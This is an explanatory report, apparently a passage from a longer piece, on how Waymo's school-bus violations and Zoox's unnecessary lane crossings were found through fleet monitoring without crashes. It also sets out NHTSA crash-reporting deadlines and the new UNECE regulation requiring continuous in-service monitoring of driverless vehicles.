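The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. At two million miles a week, this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Crash counts would not have revealed the fault, and an average over all driving would have shown very little. To find it, someone had to count how often the cars passed stopped school buses. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the installation.

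This chronology is Waymo's own, but people outside the company also found the problem. NHTSA opened its investigation after a robotaxi in Georgia drove around a bus near children who were getting off, and it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on the agency's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company had stopped driving during pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

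It is less clear whether the fix worked. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, but the district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so incidents per encounter with a stopped bus would be better evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates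 if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

The case is good evidence that fleet data can reveal a fault without a crash. It also shows why monitoring has to continue after the repair, using the same measure.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes how one of its vehicles made a wide right turn on 26 August 2025 and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. The company searched its field data for similar events and by 5 December had found 62 unnecessary lane crossings, none of which had led to a collision. The crossings had several causes, including mislabelled parked vehicles, sudden changes of route and clumsy attempts to keep intersections clear. An update in November dealt with only some of these causes, so Zoox kept counting crossings and installed another update in December.

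### What companies must report

In the United States, companies that NHTSA has named in its Standing General Order must report certain crashes on public roads. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework* explains that an amendment in force since June 2025 replaced a one-day deadline with five days. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current duties for vehicles that drive themselves:

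| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car hit something | The 15th of the following month |

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect more types of report. The agency declined, saying that reports of near misses and successful automatic interventions would add to companies' burden. It describes its reporting order as an early-warning mechanism and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

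The order can miss drift that has not yet caused a crash. Neither Waymo's school-bus incidents before the recall nor Zoox's 62 lane crossings involved a collision, so the crash rules did not require the companies to report them. Companies must still tell NHTSA about safety defects, but only after someone has recognised one, which depends on the company's own monitoring or on complaints from the public.

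On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and must continuously monitor and report the vehicle's performance on the road. According to the GlobalAutoRegs record of a March meeting, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from operation than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

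This approach suits learned components, whose faults may appear only after millions of miles, but its results depend heavily on which measures a manufacturer chooses and how honestly it counts. Both sets of rules concern road vehicles, so a warehouse operator that wants its robots' manufacturer to report near misses, late detections or a rising miss rate has to put those duties and the triggers for reporting into the contract.
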